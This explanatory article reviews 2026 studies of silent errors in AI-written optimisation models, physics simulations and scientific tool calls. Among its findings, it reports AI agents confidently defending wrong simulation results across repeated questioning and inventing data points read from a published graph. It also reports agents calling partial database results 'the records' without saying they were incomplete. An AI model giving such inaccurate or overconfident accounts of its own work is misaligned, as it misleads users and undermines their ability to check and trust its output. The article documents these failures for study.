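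The most common errors vary with the problems and the models. In *OptArgus*, specialists labelled 6,292 outputs from 13 models, among them Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several small Qwen3 models. They found variable errors in 1,126 outputs, implementation errors in 675, constraint errors in 571 and objective errors in only 92. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks missing or incorrect constraints first and wrong variable types second, with wrong objectives again last. The problems in *OptArgus* are mostly simple. *OptArgus* found no suitable place in its 484 correct models to plant 25 of its 83 error types, so counts from such problems underestimate errors that need a more complicated structure.

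### How often a program that runs is wrong

*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces RetailOpt-190, a benchmark of 190 problems made from 38 templates with five sets of numbers each. A retailer decides how much of each product to order and when, with 10 to 30 constraints on shelf life, storage, delivery times and substitution between products. The problems are difficult because the constraints interact, since short shelf lives affect how much storage is useful, and limited storage affects when to order. An answer counts as correct if its total cost is within 0.01 per cent of the reference.

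The table compares the results with those on MAMO-ComplexLP, a set of 203 shorter problems with more separate constraints. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Benchmark | Model | Feasible solution returned | Correct | Wrong among those returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetailOpt-190 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 0.5% | about 99% |
| RetailOpt-190 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 22.6% | about 69% |
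| MAMO-ComplexLP | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.6% | 60.1% | about 36% |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 70.4% | about 25% |

DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 0.5 per cent means it got one of the 190 problems right. Accepting answers within 1 per cent of the reference raises its score only to 3.7 per cent (26.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6), so small numerical errors don't explain the low score. DeepSeek-V3.2 also returned feasible solutions more often than Claude Opus 4.6 but was right far less often, so a user who judged the two models by feasibility on these problems would have picked the less accurate one.

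Lian and colleagues describe errors that are easy to make and hard to see. If a program doesn't state that the shelves start with no older stock, the solver adds some in the first week at no cost, and the total cost falls almost to zero. If stock ages in the wrong direction, it never spoils. In pilot tests with four leading models, about 35 per cent of attempts reversed the substitution rule, letting basic goods stand in for premium ones instead of the other way round.

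Some of the failures may come from a flaw in the benchmark. In the paper's example, the prompt divides each order among the depots in fixed proportions, but the reference model lets the solver choose the division. Where storage is tight, a program that followed the prompt could miss the reference value. This mismatch would not explain the gap between the two language models, because both faced the same problems.

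Repair increased correct answers but also left users with more silent errors. With *ReLoop*'s checks and repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 returned a feasible solution every time, and its share of correct answers rose to 31.1 per cent. But the share of all problems with a feasible, wrong answer also rose, from about half to more than two-thirds, because most of the programs that had failed visibly now ran and gave wrong answers.

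Small models trained specifically for optimisation also produce programs that solve but give wrong answers. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 458 runs by five such models that ended with the status "optimal". The objective value was wrong in 166 of them, or 36.2 per cent. The benchmark has 561 tasks, adapted from existing problem sets so that each benefits from a particular expert modelling technique. This makes them harder than the usual word problems, though the techniques mainly affect solving speed. The paper also tested 11 stronger general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its main finding for these was that most of their correct programs took longer to solve than the expert's version, in one GPT-5.5 case about 236 times as long.

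Stronger models do much better on easy problems. Li and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the *OptArgus* panel because the two models made too few mistakes on its 484 problems to be worth the labelling. On six benchmarks that include harder sets, however, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol got only 51.2 per cent right when it wrote the model and then the code without worked examples. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.8 per cent overall, with 73.6 per cent on NLP4LP, whose problems are fairly short, 23.5 per cent on OptMATH and 11.8 per cent on ComplexOR. Crashes count as failures in these figures, so the failure rate is an upper limit on the rate of silent errors. *NLData2Opt* (2026), whose problems require the agent to derive or predict the parameters from data, again found that models, including Claude Opus 4.6, produced fewer correct objective values than programs that compiled.

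According to the survey by Peran and colleagues, pure coding errors, which a model can fix by reading the solver's error messages, make up only 21 to 31 per cent of failures. The survey also puts the share of faulty reference answers in common benchmarks at 15 to 54 per cent. *ASTOR* (2026) corrects several of these by hand. One NLP4LP problem was labelled "optimal" although the advertising it required cost more than the budget allowed, so no feasible plan existed. A model that correctly reported this would have been marked wrong. Accuracy figures on the older benchmarks are therefore rough and can be too high or too low.

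### Projects from real clients

Most benchmark problems state everything the model needs, but clients often don't. A client might mention the contract for 30 lamps only if asked. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects in ten industries, worth $3.68 million in total. The agent gets the client's original brief and data files, with identifying details removed. It can question a simulated client, which answers from a fixed list of business facts and gives no modelling advice. A hidden program then checks the agent's plan against the client's actual rules and compares its value with that of the solution the client accepted from human experts.

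"Feasible" therefore has a stricter meaning here than in a solver's status message. The solver would report the plan for 20 lamps as feasible, but a checker of this kind would reject it. A task counts as a success only if the agent's plans pass on every test case.

Wang and colleagues ran 11 recent models as agents in Claude Code, five times on each task. Grok 4.6 delivered feasible plans most often, in 88.4 per cent of runs, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 82.6, Qwen3.8-Max at 78.7 and Claude Opus 5 at 77.4. Hy3 was lowest at 45.2. Feasible plans were nearly as good as the experts' or slightly better, averaging between 96.9 and 101.0 per cent of the expert value. These averages can't be used to rank the models, because each covers only the tasks for which that model produced a feasible plan, but they do show that the models fall short mainly on feasibility. Grok 4.6's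 overall score trailed the experts' by 13.5 points, and infeasible plans accounted for 11.6 of them.

Claude Opus 5 also failed more predictably than GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max. Its results varied little between runs of the same task, while theirs varied several times as much.

Specialists then read the records of the runs and assigned each confirmed error to the point where it began. Their eight categories are:

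- understanding of the problem
- data and parameters
- choice of decision variables
- static constraints, which apply at a single moment
- dynamic constraints, which link one period to the next
- uncertainty and what is known when
- the objective and the client's preferences
- implementation and delivery

Wang and colleagues give no overall share for formulation errors, but it appears to be large, judging by the figures for individual models. Implementation was the biggest category for only two of the 11 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Hy3, and accounted for about a third of the errors in each. The rest arose in understanding the problem, handling the data or formulating the model. Errors in static constraints made up 42.7 per cent of Claude Opus 5's total. Errors in the objective and in uncertainty together made up 69.0 per cent of the total for Grok 4.6 and 70.5 per cent for Muse Spark 1.3.

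These are shares of errors, and one run can contain several, so they can't be read as shares of failed deliveries. The study also doesn't record how many infeasible plans were presented to the client as finished. In some cases the agent presumably admitted that it had run out of time or ideas. With 31 tasks, a model's feasibility rate also depends heavily on which projects were included. *OR-License* is still the best available evidence on recent models doing this kind of work, because its tasks have the gaps and ambiguities of real requests and its checker applies the client's own rules.

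*FrontierOR* (2026) gives a much lower figure, but it mainly measures the design of fast algorithms. It tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 180 tasks from published operations research papers, and the best model succeeded on 39 per cent of the test cases. To succeed, a program had to return a feasible plan within 1 per cent of the value found by the commercial solver Gurobi, and do so at least as fast. The problems are large, with a median of about 40,000 variables, and Gurobi itself failed to prove its answer optimal within an hour in 52.3 per cent of the reference runs. A program with a perfectly faithful model can therefore fail because it is too slow. The task descriptions also contain all the necessary information, so the agent never has to discover a missing rule. For these reasons, the best model's 61 per cent failure rate is not a rate of silent modelling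 errors.

### When the right value comes from a wrong model

Most of these studies judge a model by its objective value, but a wrong model can pass that test. Suppose the agent includes the contract for the lamps but omits the limit on what the van can hold. The solver still returns the right plan for this week, 30 lamps and 40 clocks for $2,400, because all 70 pieces fit in the van.

Next month the workshop gets 20 more machine hours and runs the same program again. The best plan is now 40 lamps and 40 clocks, for $2,800. The faulty program returns 30 lamps and 60 clocks, for $3,000, but the van can't hold those 90 pieces. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li, 2026) treats such cases as a separate class of errors, which comparing optimal values provably cannot reveal. Peran and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model reached exactly the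 right value with only half of the required constraints.

To find out how common this is, Wu and colleagues read all 359 programs by DeepSeek V4 Flash that had produced a correct value. Four of them, or 1.1 per cent, contained a real modelling error:

- One left out a minimum of five large boxes, but the best plan used six.
- One read a minimum order of ten chairs from a supplier as ten orders, or 100 chairs. The rule applied only to buyers who also used another supplier, and the cheapest plan avoided both.
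- One gave every network link the same bandwidth in both directions. The best route did not use the altered links.
- One swapped the signs for shortage and surplus, which let unmet demand escape its penalty. A plan with no penalties existed anyway, so the total was the same.

All four errors could change the answer if the data changed, for instance if the best plan needed only four large boxes.

*OptArgus*, an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, reported a much wider range. Among outputs with the right value, the share with a wrong optimisation model ranged from 1.0 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5 (4 of 388) to 31.1 per cent for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B (110 of 354), an older model trained for optimisation. For DeepSeek-V3.2 it was 5.1 per cent. Wrong models probably gave the right value partly because variable errors were the most common kind, and many simple problems have whole-number answers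 even when the program doesn't require them.

Scoring by value alone can even rank the wrong language model first. SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained with rewards based on the solver's output, matched the reference value on 90.3 per cent of the *OptArgus* problems, more than any other model in the panel. Only 71.9 per cent of its outputs were fully correct, which put it seventh of 13. Kimi-K2.5 matched slightly fewer values, at 88.6 per cent, but 85.1 per cent of its outputs were fully correct.

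The count of four in 359 can't serve as a general rate because it covers only one LLM and one set of problems. Even for that combination, there are so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3 per cent. The count does suggest that accidental matches add little to the benchmark score of a reasonably strong LLM. It was also uncommon for a faithful optimisation model to have its value marked wrong. Of the 330 programs with wrong values whose faithfulness Wu and colleagues could settle, only nine represented the problem correctly. Their screening had picked out those 330 programs as suspect, so the true share of faithful ones may be somewhat higher.

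The low count means that a reference value would expose nearly all of the wrong models, but a user with a real problem doesn't have one. In the same experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash failed to produce the right value on 442 of the 801 problems, compared with four accidental matches. The accidental matches matter mainly to people who reuse a model, such as a clinic manager who checks the first week's rota, finds it sound, and runs the same program every week afterwards.

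## How a physical simulation can be wrong and still converge

Wrong equations for heat, flow or chemistry can go unnoticed, just as a missing constraint can, and they are harder to spot by reading. The workshop owner could count lamps, but few people would notice a density missing from a gas transport equation.

The most detailed record of such errors is *False Summit and Silent Drift*, a June 2026 case study of one newcomer building one simulation. It introduces the term "false summit" for a simulation that converges and looks physically plausible but contains the wrong physics. It also introduces "silent drift" for cases where an unchecked number or assumption enters the model early and goes unnoticed through the later stages of development.

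### A newcomer, a furnace and two agents

The researcher had studied electrical engineering as an undergraduate and could write basic Python and C, but had never taken a course in fluid mechanics or heat transfer. The researcher was also new to MOOSE, the open-source simulation software, and to the process being simulated. In this process, methane flows through a hot tube and over copper foil, where it leaves graphene, a layer of carbon one atom thick.

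The tube is 60 cm long and 2.54 cm wide, and the pressure inside is about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. A mixture of argon, hydrogen and a little methane enters at 300 K, roughly room temperature, and the furnace heats it to 1273 K (1,000 °C). The hot gas is about a quarter as dense, so it moves faster. At the foil, methane deposits carbon while hydrogen etches some of it away. These processes affect each other, so the simulation has to solve them together.

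In April and May 2026 the researcher worked with two agents, Codex running GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, under three conditions:

- Direct prompting: a single prompt asked for the complete simulation.
- Staged, without literature: the agent built the model in six stages, knowing only the geometry and the operating conditions.
- Staged, with literature: the agent went through the same stages with four added instructions from published work.

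The four instructions were to include hydrogen in both activation and etching, use ∇·(ρuY) for methane transport, compute graphene coverage with a bounded differential equation, and let partial pressure determine how densely graphene starts to form. They were worded as orders because the agents followed orders more reliably than the same facts given as background.

The researcher fixed a criterion for each stage before starting it:

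| Stage | What it adds | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends of the tube, 1273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane spreading through the gas | No drop in methane while nothing consumes it |
| 3 | Gas flow | Speed at the centre twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | Gas speeds up in line with its falling density |
| 5 | Methane carried by the heated flow, without a reaction | Mass conserved within 1%, no drop in methane |
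| 6 | Graphene growth and etching | Coverage between 0 and 1; methane flows balance within 0.3%; turning the reaction off restores Stage 5 |

Each criterion had to rest on something outside the simulation, such as a hand calculation, a conservation law or a published value. The agent's own explanations did not count as evidence.

### Fewer prompts, but no end to the errors

Direct prompting never produced a simulation that converged. Both agents combined incompatible modules, left out the terms that connect one process to another, and chose unsuitable solver settings. The error messages showed that something was wrong, though they gave a newcomer little help in fixing it. The silent errors occurred in the staged conditions, where the agents got much further.

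| | GPT, no literature | GPT, with literature | Claude, no literature | Claude, with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, Stages 1–5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Prompts, Stage 6 | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Major corrections by the researcher | 12 | 4–5 | 12 | 5–6 |
| Input files that converged on the first run | about 52% | 100% | about 85% | 100% |

The literature instructions cut the prompts for the final stage by 91 per cent with GPT and 64 per cent with Claude. They also reduced the share of GPT's final-stage effort spent on debugging from about half to roughly 15 per cent.

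With literature provided, every input file converged on its first run, but the researcher still had to make four to six major corrections with each agent. Anyone who checked only for convergence would have accepted all the files unchanged.

The researcher sorted the failures into eight categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Geometry | GPT swapped the tube's long and short axes |
| Missing physics | GPT left out the methane carried by the flow |
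| Mismatch with the software | A MOOSE module rejected the density that Claude tried to give it |
| Form of the equation | Both agents used ∇·(uY) instead of ∇·(ρuY) |
| Units and parameters | Claude entered carbon's molar mass as 12 kg/mol instead of 0.012 |
| Numerical stability | A workaround by Claude broke mass conservation by 4.4% |
| Coupling between modules | Claude's coverage calculation used a fixed methane value instead of the local one |
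| Confident misvalidation | Claude defended wrong results with plausible physics |

Not every mismatch with the software raised an error. Claude once attached the surface reaction to an internal boundary, and MOOSE accepted the reaction but ignored it. A reader checking the input file would still have found the reaction there, as with the workshop's contract that never reached the code.

Confident misvalidation occurred in three of the four staged runs, including both with literature.

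### Methane that disappears without a reaction

The most instructive false summit came from leaving one density out of the transport equation. Let ρ be the density of the gas, u its velocity and Y the fraction of its mass that is methane. The divergence, written ∇·, measures how much more flows out of a small region than into it. In steady flow, as much gas leaves a region as enters it:

∇·(ρu) = 0

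If the flow simply carries the methane along and nothing consumes it, the same holds for the methane:

∇·(ρuY) = 0

The product rule splits the left side into two parts:

∇·(ρuY) = Y ∇·(ρu) + ρu·∇Y

Conservation of mass makes Y ∇·(ρu) zero, so ρu·∇Y must also be zero. The methane fraction Y therefore stays constant along the flow, however much the gas heats up or accelerates.

Without literature, both agents used ∇·(uY) = 0 instead. The product rule now gives

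u·∇Y = −Y ∇·u

For a fluid of constant density, ∇·u is zero and the two equations agree. But a gas expands as it heats, and in the hot part of this tube ∇·u reaches about 100 per second. The term −Y ∇·u then acts like a chemical reaction that consumes methane, although the model contains no reaction.

A one-dimensional version shows how large the effect can be. The faulty equation keeps the product uY constant, so Y falls in proportion as u rises. Conservation of mass keeps ρu constant, and the density of an ideal gas at steady pressure is inversely proportional to its temperature. The velocity therefore rises in proportion to the temperature, and

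Y(hot) / Y(inlet) = u(inlet) / u(hot) = 300 / 1273 ≈ 0.24

About three-quarters of the methane fraction vanishes, and it does so in the heated zone, where a real reaction would consume methane.

The figures in *False Summit and Silent Drift* do not clearly confirm this calculation. With the faulty term in place, the methane fraction fell by less than 1 per cent, in a small dip around the foil. The one-dimensional calculation leaves out diffusion, which counteracts the effect by evening out the methane. The paper does report a drop to about 27 per cent of the inlet value, but in a variant where the researcher had effectively removed transport by flow to suppress the error, so the closeness to the calculated 24 per cent may be a coincidence.

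The small dip may be the more misleading result. In the corrected models with the reaction running, the methane fraction varied by only about 0.008 per cent. The false dip was dozens of times larger and appeared exactly where the reaction should be. A newcomer would probably take it as a sign that the chemistry was working.

Turning off the reaction is a good test because any remaining drop in methane must be false. The paper recommends comparing the inlet with the outlet and rejecting any difference above 0.01 per cent. But this comparison could miss the error, because the gas cools back to 300 K before it leaves the tube. In the one-dimensional calculation, that cooling reverses the error and returns the methane fraction to its inlet value. The Stage 2 criterion is safer because it allows no false drop anywhere in the tube.

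The repair took several attempts. The obvious fix failed because MOOSE's ready-made module for incompressible flow had no input for density. The next attempt was the workaround that broke mass conservation. Switching to a different set of MOOSE modules, which treat ρY as the conserved quantity, solved the problem. In the run with literature, Claude kept the density in the flow term, as instructed, but left it out of the diffusion term.

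### One explanation for several wrong models

The errors in the surface chemistry were harder to find because the agent kept defending them. If θ is the share of the foil that graphene covers, the model needs

dθ/dt = (J_dep − J_etch) / Γ

where J_dep is the rate at which carbon arrives, J_etch the rate at which hydrogen removes it, and Γ the amount in a full layer. Carbon settles on bare copper, so J_dep must contain a factor such as (1 − θ), which slows the growth as the foil fills up. J_etch must contain θ, since hydrogen can only remove graphene that is there. The two rates eventually balance, in this case at a coverage of 0.95.

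Claude Opus 4.6, working with the literature instructions, went through three wrong versions of this model:

- One left out both the factor (1 − θ) and the etching, although the agent had repeatedly discussed self-limiting growth.
- Another attached the reaction to the ineffective boundary, used a fixed methane concentration and mixed up its units.
- The last contained an inverted density formula, and the foil was 98.5 per cent covered after half a second, about 200 times too fast.

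For each version, Claude attributed the result to a low Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast the flow supplies the reactants. When the number is far below one, fresh methane arrives much faster than the foil can use it, so the methane fraction hardly changes.

The explanation is physically sound, and the corrected model does show almost no change in methane. But a model whose reaction has accidentally stopped also shows almost no change, so the user can't rely on the explanation to tell whether the model works. GPT gave the same explanation when methane at the outlet exactly matched methane at the inlet, but the real cause was a density error that had reduced the deposition to nearly zero. The researcher found the error by making the foil artificially thick.

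A low Damköhler number also doesn't determine how long the foil takes to fill. Estimating that time requires dividing the amount of carbon in a full layer by the rate at which methane arrives. A full layer contains 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles of carbon per square metre. In Claude's corrected model, methane reaches the foil at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms, or 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ moles, per square metre per second. Filling the layer at that rate takes about 90 seconds, so a fill time of half a second should have looked wrong.

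When the researcher questioned the half-second result, Claude defended it. After a second prompt it gave a more detailed version of the argument, and after a third it framed the argument differently but reached the same conclusion. The faulty model also met the numerical criteria for Stage 6, since coverage stayed between 0 and 1 and the mass balance was almost perfect, but nobody had set a criterion for time. Only a manual check of the equations and the code revealed the errors. The paper's account of them is not quite consistent, since the main text describes the inverted density as speeding up the reaction and the appendix describes it as nearly stopping it.

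### An inlet velocity four times too high

The clearest case of silent drift began in Stage 3, when GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second. The correct value was 3.45, which anyone can work out from the flow rate. The gas supply was 100.5 standard cubic centimetres per minute, meaning the volume the gas would have at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure. This is 1.675 × 10⁻⁶ cubic metres per second. At 300 K and the tube's pressure of 106.6 pascals, the gas takes up more room:

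1.675 × 10⁻⁶ × (101,325 / 106.6) × (300 / 273) ≈ 1.75 × 10⁻³ m³/s

Dividing by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 × 10⁻⁴ square metres gives 3.45 metres per second.

With 1273 K instead of 300 K, the same calculation gives 14.6. GPT may therefore have used the furnace temperature for gas that had not yet entered the furnace, although the paper doesn't explain the error. That value would have been right for the hot part of the tube, so it didn't look absurd.

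The Stage 3 criterion could not catch this mistake because it checked the ratio of the centre speed to the inlet speed, which is the same for any inlet speed. The criterion itself is also doubtful, because gas at the centre moves at twice the average speed in a round tube but only one and a half times the average in a flat two-dimensional cross-section, which the study describes. Setting a criterion in advance helps only if the criterion is right and tests the quantity that is wrong.

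According to the paper, the error persisted through 13 prompts, until the researcher recalculated the velocity in Stage 6. Before then, every simulation with flow sent about four times too much methane through the tube.

GPT's other early mistakes stayed hidden in a similar way. It once left the copper foil out of the model, which made no visible difference until the researcher looked for the two fast streams that should form around the foil. It also began Stage 4 with the Boussinesq approximation, a common simplification that assumes density hardly changes, although here the density changes fourfold. Replacing the approximation took three more prompts.

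### Finished models that still disagree

Both agents ended up with models that met the criteria, and MOOSE's open source code helped, since the researcher could read which equation each module computes. But the finished models disagree on how strongly the deposition rate responds to temperature, which matters to anyone who wants to adjust the furnace. A rate constant is proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the activation energy, R the gas constant and T the temperature. GPT's models used 68.7 kilojoules per mole for E and Claude's used 154.0. Raising the furnace temperature by 50 K therefore increases the rate constant by 28 per cent in GPT's models and by 73 per cent in Claude's, and only a small part of that gap comes from the different forms of their equations.

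The models also differ in how long deposition takes. The deposition rate in GPT's models implies that a layer fills in about 15 minutes, compared with 90 seconds in Claude's. Another rate in the paper for Claude's model implies 29 minutes. The agents proposed the etching parameters, and nobody calibrated the growth rates against measurements from this reactor. In one case the researcher raised a deposition parameter 53-fold because the original value produced no visible growth. *False Summit and Silent Drift* therefore presents the results as physically consistent illustrations, not predictions. The criteria mostly test verification, and validation would require measurements from the reactor.

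A single case also can't show how often such errors occur. One person worked through all the conditions, so lessons from one run could have helped in another. The same person also classified the failures. The newcomer may have had expert help, because the paper's other author had already published on graphene growth using flow simulations. The GPT model changed from 5.4 to 5.5 during the longest stage, and stronger models have appeared since. The case does show that these errors can occur and how each escaped notice, and the algebra of the missing density holds for any model or user.

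### How often a simulation runs but is wrong

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) reports a mechanics benchmark, which provides counts that a case study cannot. The researchers asked language models to simulate pendulums, engine mechanisms, simple vehicles and other systems of connected rigid bodies. Each model wrote a program for the simulator Exudyn from each of 1,000 descriptions, made from 50 templates with 20 sets of numbers each. The researchers compared each program with an expert's version on how the parts were connected, what parameters they had, and how they moved.

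The eight best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, failed to complete the simulation in 9.9 per cent of tasks on average. In another 17.1 per cent, the simulation ran but failed at least one comparison. The results for two proprietary models show how this pattern changes as models improve:

| Model | Simulation did not complete | Ran, but failed a comparison | Ran, but moved differently |
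|---|---|---|---|
| Best eight open-weight models | 9.9% | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 12.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 3.6% |

The last column is a subset of the one before it, and both follow from the published success rates. Claude Opus 4.8 made fewer silent errors than the other models, but about 97 per cent of its failures were silent, compared with about 63 per cent for the open-weight group. A user of Claude Opus 4.8 would see almost no runs fail and could conclude that it made almost no mistakes.

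The 17.1 per cent figure probably overstates how many users would get a wrong answer. Some simulations moved correctly despite a wrong parameter. For example, a ball dropped in a vacuum falls the same way whatever its mass, so a wrong mass makes no difference until the ball hits something. The comparison can also mark a correct model as wrong if the model represents a combined spring and damper as two separate parts. The last column is therefore a better guide to wrong answers.

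The test was easier than real use in other ways. The descriptions contained all the necessary numbers, and the test software inserted the expert's solver settings, so the models could not make errors such as choosing an unsuitable time step. Gerstmayr and colleagues also found that the best model exposed about as many human errors in the tasks and expert solutions as it made itself.

Success rates were much lower when the models also had to create flexible parts and assemble them. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 65.4 per cent of these tasks and GPT-5.2 in 59.6 per cent. In one task, a table had to stand on the floor. The table's position was defined by the middle of its top, so the correct height was the length of the legs plus half the thickness of the top. Many models used only the length of the legs. With legs of 70 centimetres and a top 4 centimetres thick, the table would start with its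 feet 2 centimetres below the floor.

### When the source or the instructions are incomplete

Published work helped the graphene researcher, but it can also introduce errors. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from Idaho National Laboratory. The team used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to rebuild a published model of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel. Neutrons damage the lithium ceramic that holds the tritium, creating defects that trap it. Heating can free the tritium directly or by repairing the defects.

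If C is the amount of trapped tritium and k is the rate at which heating repairs defects, the equation for C needs a term −kC. The original publication left this term out, and so did the agent. The resulting model overestimated the trapped tritium and did not respond properly to the repair of defects. Automated checks missed the omission, but people who could reason about what the equation should contain found it through review and extensive testing.

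Comparison with experiment may not expose a missing term either, once someone has tuned the model to fit, because other parameters can shift to values that compensate for the omission. The team later tuned the tritium model's parameters to the measurements, which reduced its error from 23.1 to 9.2 per cent.

The measurements can also be wrong if an agent extracts them. In a second project, on hydrogen in tungsten, Bhave and colleagues asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to read data points from a published graph. It skipped some points, made up others and gave no indication of uncertainty. The team eventually read the points by hand. If they had used the invented points, they would have validated the simulation against false data.

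An agent can also make the wrong choice when its instructions are explicit. Brown and colleagues reported an example from fisheries science in *Fish and Fisheries* in 2026. According to their own account of the study, Seascapemodels' *AI agents can create convincing ecological models*, they gave agents three modelling tasks with specifications several pages long. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two hosted versions of Kimi K2, and attempted each task ten times.

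One task was a yield-per-recruit analysis, which estimates the catch that a fishery gets from each young fish entering the stock. The specification told the agents not to apply natural mortality to the first age class, but both Claude models repeatedly did so. In a simple version of the calculation, R young fish enter the stock, and the number at each later age is

N(a+1) = N(a) · e^(−M−F)

where M is natural mortality and F is fishing mortality. The correct starting number is N(1) = R. With the mistake it becomes R · e^(−M), which reduces every later number, and therefore the whole catch, by the same factor. If M is 0.2, the estimated catch is 18 per cent too low at every level of fishing. The curve of catch against fishing keeps its shape and peaks in the same place, so nothing in the plot looks wrong.

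Another task related the number of fish to the condition of the coral. The researchers deliberately left a standard check for collinearity out of the specification to see whether the agents would make it anyway. Collinearity means that two of the explanatory measurements rise and fall together. Seascapemodels reports that the data had strong collinearity and that none of the agents checked for it. If live coral cover and the roughness of the reef always increase together, for instance, the data can't show which of them the fish respond to. The statistical model will still run and give a separate effect for each, and a conservation manager could use those figures to decide which one to restore.

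## What is lost between tools and between steps

The agents in the coral study had all the data they needed and skipped a check. In other cases the method and equations are sound, but a database returns only part of what it holds, or one step passes a number in the wrong units to the next. Every step appears to have worked, so the output gives no sign that anything was lost.

### One call to a database

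When an agent looks something up in a database, it calls a wrapper, which queries the database through its API (application programming interface), the channel other software uses. A person who opens the database's website bypasses the wrapper and may see information that never reaches an agent.

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited these calls in ToolUniverse, a collection of wrappers that connects agents to scientific databases and software. They count a silent failure when the call appears to succeed, the returned information is incomplete, altered or ambiguous, and nothing tells the agent or the user. They distinguish seven places where it can begin:

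| Place | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tool itself | The database lacks or blurs the information | ChIP-Atlas, which records where proteins attach to DNA, files a chemically modified form of the protein SMAD3 under plain SMAD3 |
| API, whole function | The website offers a function that software cannot call | ChIP-Atlas compares sets of experiments only on its website |
| API, in part | The API leaves out some fields or filters | BiGG Models, a library of metabolic models, shows a model's organism on its website, but the API returns a blank |
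| Wrapper, whole function | The API offers a function, but no wrapper calls it | The API of AMPSphere, a peptide database, gives overall totals that agents cannot request |
| Wrapper, in part | The wrapper discards some of what the API returns | The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, drops the figures for completeness and contamination |
| Agent cannot use the output | The output is too long or in an unreadable format | None confirmed in the audit |
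| Agent misreads the output | The data arrive intact, but the agent misinterprets them | The agent took a logarithmic score from ChIP-Atlas for a raw count |

The audit covered 15 databases and 198 test cases, using an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A second agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, read each database's documentation, release notes and bug reports, proposed possible failures, and then judged whether the test requests had triggered them. Two of the researchers repeated the tests by hand and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 occurred at the API, 25 at the wrapper, and 11 either in the databases themselves or in the agent's reading of the output. The researchers could not place the other three.

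The 91 failures make up 46 per cent of the test cases, but this is not a failure rate for scientific tools, because Singh and colleagues chose the 15 databases whose documentation pointed to problems. One passage of the paper calls the choice random, but even then the test cases would target suspected faults. Singh and colleagues also do not count how many of the 91 failures led to a wrong answer. If a function exists only on a website, for example, an agent might tell the user that it can't run it. The split between API and wrapper is approximate, since they assign some limits to the wrapper while describing them as the API's.

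A missing quality figure does more damage than a missing function because the agent can carry on without the figure. A user might ask which genes a bacterium carries, and the agent might pick a genome from a contaminated sample because it never received the contamination figure that the API supplied. Some of the genes in its answer would then belong to another organism.

An agent can misinterpret a ChIP-Atlas score even when it has complete data. The score is −10·log₁₀(q), where q measures how likely a signal is to be a false discovery. A score of 50 means q = 10⁻⁵, and a score of 100 means q = 10⁻¹⁰. An agent that reads the scores as counts would call the second signal twice as strong, although its q is 100,000 times smaller.

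### How a partial list becomes "the records"

The Electron Microscopy Data Bank holds more than 61,000 three-dimensional structures, but a search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000 of them. An agent that receives 1,000 rows and a success message has no obvious reason to think there are more.

Suppose a user asks what share of the records matching a search date from after 2020. The search matches 4,000 records, of which 2,400 (60 per cent) are that recent, but the agent receives only the first 1,000. If the database lists the oldest records first, all 1,000 are from 2020 or earlier, and the agent reports 0 per cent. If it lists the newest first, the agent reports 100 per cent. In both cases, a statistics tool later in the workflow would do its arithmetic correctly on the records it received.

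If the agent writes "of the records" instead of "of the first 1,000 records", it turns a result from one limited search into a claim about the whole field. Singh and colleagues call this silent amplification. They noticed that the agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login or an unavailable service, but often did not mention that a list might be incomplete.

### Empty results and ignored filters

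A search term that the database does not recognise can produce an empty list instead of an error. In one ToolUniverse test, the agent had to find clinical trials that had violated a US reporting law. It searched ClinicalTrials.gov for "FDAAA 801 violations", but the site uses the term "FDAAA 801", so the search returned nothing. A user could easily conclude that there had been no violations.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in commercial data services, which agents call in much the same way as scientific databases. One service finds people by seniority and company size. A search for "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 results, while the same search for "vice_president" returned none and gave no error message. When the size range was written as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same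 number as with no size range. A careful user might question an empty list, but this result looks like a successful search.

Whether the service returned an error for a bad value depended on how it described its inputs. None of the 111 faulty requests failed silently when the input had machine-readable rules, such as a list of permitted values, but 44 of 61 did when the rules appeared only in a sentence meant for human readers. A separate survey of 721,320 inputs in public API descriptions found that only 15.2 per cent had any rule that software could check.

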